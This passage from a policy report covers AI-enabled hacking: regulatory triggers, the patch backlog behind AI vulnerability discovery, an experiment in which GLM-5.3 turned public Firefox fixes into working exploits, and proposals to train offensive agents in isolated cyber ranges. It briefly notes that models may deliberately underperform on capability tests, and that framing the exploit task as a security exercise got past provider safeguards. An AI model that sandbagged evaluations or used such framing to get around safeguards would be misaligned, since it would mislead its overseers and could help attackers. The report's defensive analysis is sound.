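Identity checks on small customers could still be worthwhile if they were cheap and didn't depend on guessing what a job was for. Investigators who found a specialist model after an attack could ask providers which customers had rented chips when it was being trained. The checks would provide evidence to help enforce computer-crime laws, but would rarely prevent the training.

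### The triggers compared

| Trigger | What a regulator can observe | Whom it binds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training computation | The size of a training run, before it begins | Developers of very large models | Small models and cheap specialisation |
| Lower line for one subject | Computation and the share of data on that subject | Developers of models trained mainly on it | General models with a little specialised training |
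| Post-training computation | Large reinforcement-learning runs | Developers that improve a model heavily | Runs of tens of chip-hours |
| Inference computation | Heavy use of hosted models | Hosts and their largest customers | Models on private hardware |
| Measured capability | Performance on chosen tests | Anyone whose model the regulator knows about | Unreported models, untested skills and deliberate underperformance |
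| Developer's size and spending | Company accounts | Large companies, possibly for all their models | Individuals, universities and small firms that train specialists |
| Declared purpose | What a publisher says a model is for | Open researchers and security companies | Anyone who conceals the purpose |
| Use or harm | Attacks and their effects | Attackers, if investigators can identify them | Everything before the misuse |
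| Cluster and research limits | Large groups of chips and published or reported research | Chip owners, developers and researchers | Small clusters, distributed runs and consumer cards |
| Cloud customer checks | Identity, payment and chip-hours | Cloud companies and their customers | The purpose of a small job, and training at home |

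## How defenders can use the delay

Limits on chips, frontier models and large training runs can delay the spread of a hacking skill, but they can't keep it scarce permanently. The delay helps only if people use it to protect vulnerable systems. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer". The notes to Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* define it as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that making good use of these buffers is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop capabilities from spreading.

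The comparison with nuclear weapons supports this view. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could partly enforce it because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. The Vienna specialist has no comparable bottleneck because it is an 8-gigabyte file.

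*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. If a million people could attack an outdated browser, for example, faster updates would reduce the number of victims without changing the number of possible attackers. The paper recommends adaptation alongside controls on development and access, which become less practical as the number of developers grows and also block beneficial uses. Lennart Heim, one of its authors, also defends compute thresholds, which can give defenders early warning of a new skill.

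### How much time is left over

Let *S* be the number of months until a skill is widely available, and *R* the number of months defenders need to make it much less harmful, both counted from its first demonstration. The margin is:

*S* − *R*

If the margin is positive, most systems are protected by the time attackers get the skill. If it is negative, attackers have a period in which the skill works on many targets.

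In cybersecurity, *S* is usually 4 to 7 months for large open-weight models. For building exploits, the head start that Fasano and colleagues describe began on 7 April 2026, when selected defenders received Claude Mythos Preview. It ended in late August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, so *S* was a little under five months (about 145 days).

Installing patches can take more than half of that delay. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. If owners took that long to install each patch, defenders would have had about eight weeks to find a flaw, report it, and write and release the patch. Even then, half of the affected systems might still have been vulnerable when the open-weight model arrived.

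Access controls can only increase *S*, and only while they keep working. Reducing *R* has a more lasting effect, since a repaired flaw stays repaired no matter who later gets the skill. Repairs also protect against attackers who never needed AI.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Someone first has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then write and test a fix and release a new version, which every user has to install. AI has made finding flaws much faster, so more of the delay now comes from the other steps.

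Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the number of reports and repairs in May, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the number of candidate flaws at that time.

| Stage | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
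|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired after the report | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these five and a half months, maintainers received about 650 reports and fixed about 100 flaws a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and some describe flaws that aren't real.

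Checking also takes time. By November, outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be valid. Anthropic had passed only 1,862 reviewed findings to maintainers, which suggests that as many as 4,100 confirmed flaws were still waiting to be sent. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review.

Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws as repaired. Its ledger, a public register of individual flaws, lists 217 as fixed and 4,866 as reported but not fixed, according to a VulnCheck finding reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the gap between the two repair counts to different definitions. The dashboard includes every flaw for which a repair appeared after the report, whether or not the maintainer replied, while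 the ledger count covers only flaws with the status "fixed".

The apparent trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a dashboard total of 421 for September, which means that total rose by 208 over the same two months. Repairs were continuing, though they remained far behind discoveries. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a reason to prefer its own count. Neither count includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

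Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and treats this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally mean that the repairs came in time.

### The people who receive the reports

A false report can take a maintainer hours to check. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program built into many other products. In May, after hours of checking, he found that five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos Preview amounted to one minor flaw. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic, curl rejected 19, confirmed 6 as low severity and had yet to assess 9. Since late October, the project has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, which saves its maintainers work but also lets attackers read the reports.

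Maintainers also have trouble deciding what to repair first. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. Severity ratings don't help overworked volunteers prioritize if nearly every flaw is marked urgent.

Waiting is also risky because attackers could find the same flaws in the meantime. VulnCheck warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, compared with 2 in September.

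Projects with enough staff have done much better. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one flaw that was 20 years old. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the team had to put everything else aside but that defenders could now "win, decisively".

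Large vendors have also sped up. In May, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Unlike volunteer projects, these companies pay their maintainers and control their own releases.

### When a repair reveals the flaw

Open-source developers usually publish a fix in their code before users receive it in a new version. During this period, called the patch gap, anyone who studies the change can work out the flaw in the version people still use. This used to take scarce expertise. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it.

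In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model a released version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the day of that release. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to an attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. After the first instruction, it worked without help for up to 48 hours. It had to identify which published changes were security repairs, because Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements.

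GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

The experiment has several limits:

- The $1,000 covers a successful attack once everything was ready. Preparation and earlier tests brought the total spent on Firefox to more than $100,000.
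- Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. The model found it again in every attempt, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. The six results are therefore not fully independent, and hiding repairs better would not have removed that flaw.
- Epoch AI reported the second flaw, and Mozilla repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Nobody has shown that the same approach works on that version.
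- Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The researchers don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better instructions or a stronger model.

GLM-5.3 is not a small model, so the study doesn't show that small models can do this. But every past repair provides both a vulnerable and a corrected version of the program, so software could check a model's attempts automatically during training. Small models may therefore learn this skill sooner than broad hacking ability, though nobody has demonstrated it.

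Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep repairs private until they can release them, and not to publish repairs for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine those flaws. They also recommend faster releases. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but a repair published the day after one release still won't reach users for six days. An attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to prepare an attack would then have 4 to 5.5 days left to use the flaw.

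Secrecy may not last long either. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents used a rough idea of what a flaw concerned to find it before the public patch was available. Each leak is now riskier for projects that embargo news of a flaw by sharing it only with a few trusted people.

Keeping source code secret helps less than it once did. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code for the core of Windows, but when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for it, the model turned 8 of them into complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). For closed-source software like this, the dangerous period runs from the release of an update until customers install it.

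### Installing the repair

Companies have reasons to wait before installing a patch. Axios notes that security teams often test patches first in case they crash a system, and that many patches require downtime. A hospital can't restart its computers every time a vendor releases a patch.

Estimates of how quickly attackers strike appear to conflict. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. Only 23% were confirmed within a week, while 47% took more than a year.

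Rapid7's figure covers one recent quarter, while Heaton's covers the whole catalogue, including much older flaws. Heaton also counts to the date when the government listed a flaw, and attacks may have begun well before then. The two figures are compatible if attackers now move quickly on new flaws and keep using old ones for years. An organisation therefore needs a fast process for urgent repairs and a separate effort to clear its backlog.

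Defenders can fix the most urgent flaws first. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found that real attacks concentrate on a small share of published flaws. They advise defenders to rank flaws by how likely attackers are to use them, how exposed the affected systems are and how far the damage could spread. This approach could weaken if AI makes attacks easy enough that flaws once too much trouble to exploit become worth trying.

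### Training defenders' models to attack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that defenders should train offensive models themselves. Its argument starts with the cost of expert labour, which until now has limited skilled attackers to valuable targets and left everyone else facing mostly generic attacks. An AI agent can adapt its attack to thousands of targets at little extra cost, so the attack can be worthwhile even if most attempts fail. An attacker who tried 10,000 systems with a 1% success rate would still get into about 100.

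Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need agents of similar skill to find out which weaknesses attackers would use. They propose better tests of entire attacks, and training in cyber ranges.

Developers would confine the resulting agents to isolated cyber ranges, strictly limit their tools, and keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. They would test each version and use the results to decide where it may run. An offensive agent would find and confirm a flaw inside the range, and its records would then help train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. Developers could release these defensive agents widely.

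The same work could also equip attackers. Zhuo and colleagues concede that it would be very hard to keep expert hacking skill in responsible hands, and suggest access controls because a model's own refusals may not be enough. But a secure range confines only the model, so if its developers publish the practice machines or the training method, other people can train their own agent outside the range, as anyone can now do with the Vienna group's code and data.

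Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn. An organisation that uses the Vienna specialist to find a password left in a readable file can remove the password the same day. A public model that found unknown flaws in open-source software would add to a queue of more than 4,000 reports, while attackers could exploit the flaws immediately. The case for publishing is therefore much stronger for tools that check for familiar mistakes than for tools that find new flaws.

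Offensive skill could also shorten the queue. A working demonstration proves that a flaw is real and shows how serious it is. Requiring agents to produce one in a private range before reporting a flaw could spare maintainers many false alarms. Cornelißen's team checks every finding this way. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The total is much smaller than Anthropic's and the figures are self-reported, but they suggest that careful checking gets more flaws fixed per report.

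### What repair can and cannot blunt

Patching works best against known flaws in software that somebody still maintains. If every machine in the worm experiment had been up to date, the worm would have lost many of its ways in. Weak configurations are just as fixable but need a different remedy, because a vendor can't patch a password that an administrator left in a file. Most of the weaknesses the Vienna specialist learned to exploit are of this kind, so regular checks of passwords, permissions and scheduled jobs would make it much less useful.

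Patching does little against an attacker who logs in with stolen credentials, as in the June 2026 intrusion that SC Media described. It also can't stop someone from deceiving an employee or using a flaw that no defender has found. For these attacks, organisations need measures that limit the damage. Anti-Abuse reports that Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough logging. In one case, an attacker took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls, which no software update would have prevented. The bank used Mythos Preview to detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

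Some systems get fixes late or not at all. Cornelißen reports that Epoch AI's researchers worry most about routers and phones, which often wait weeks or months for updates. Zhuo and colleagues point to embedded devices and small web services that hardly anyone maintains, which attackers could use to reach more important systems. Many of these systems were safe mainly because nobody thought them worth an expert's time. A specialist model that costs a fraction of a cent per takeover removes that protection, even if it can use only old techniques.

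For the owners of such systems, *R* may be longer than any delay a government could arrange. A small clinic with no security staff won't read 5,000 vulnerability reports, and the manufacturer of its router may no longer exist. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) suggests that organisations could eventually use AI agents to find and patch flaws in other companies' products without waiting for the vendor. That would help the clinic only if someone else ran the agents and took responsibility when a patch broke something. Until then, the clinic needs automatic updates, a company paid to look after its network, or replacements for equipment that nobody can repair.
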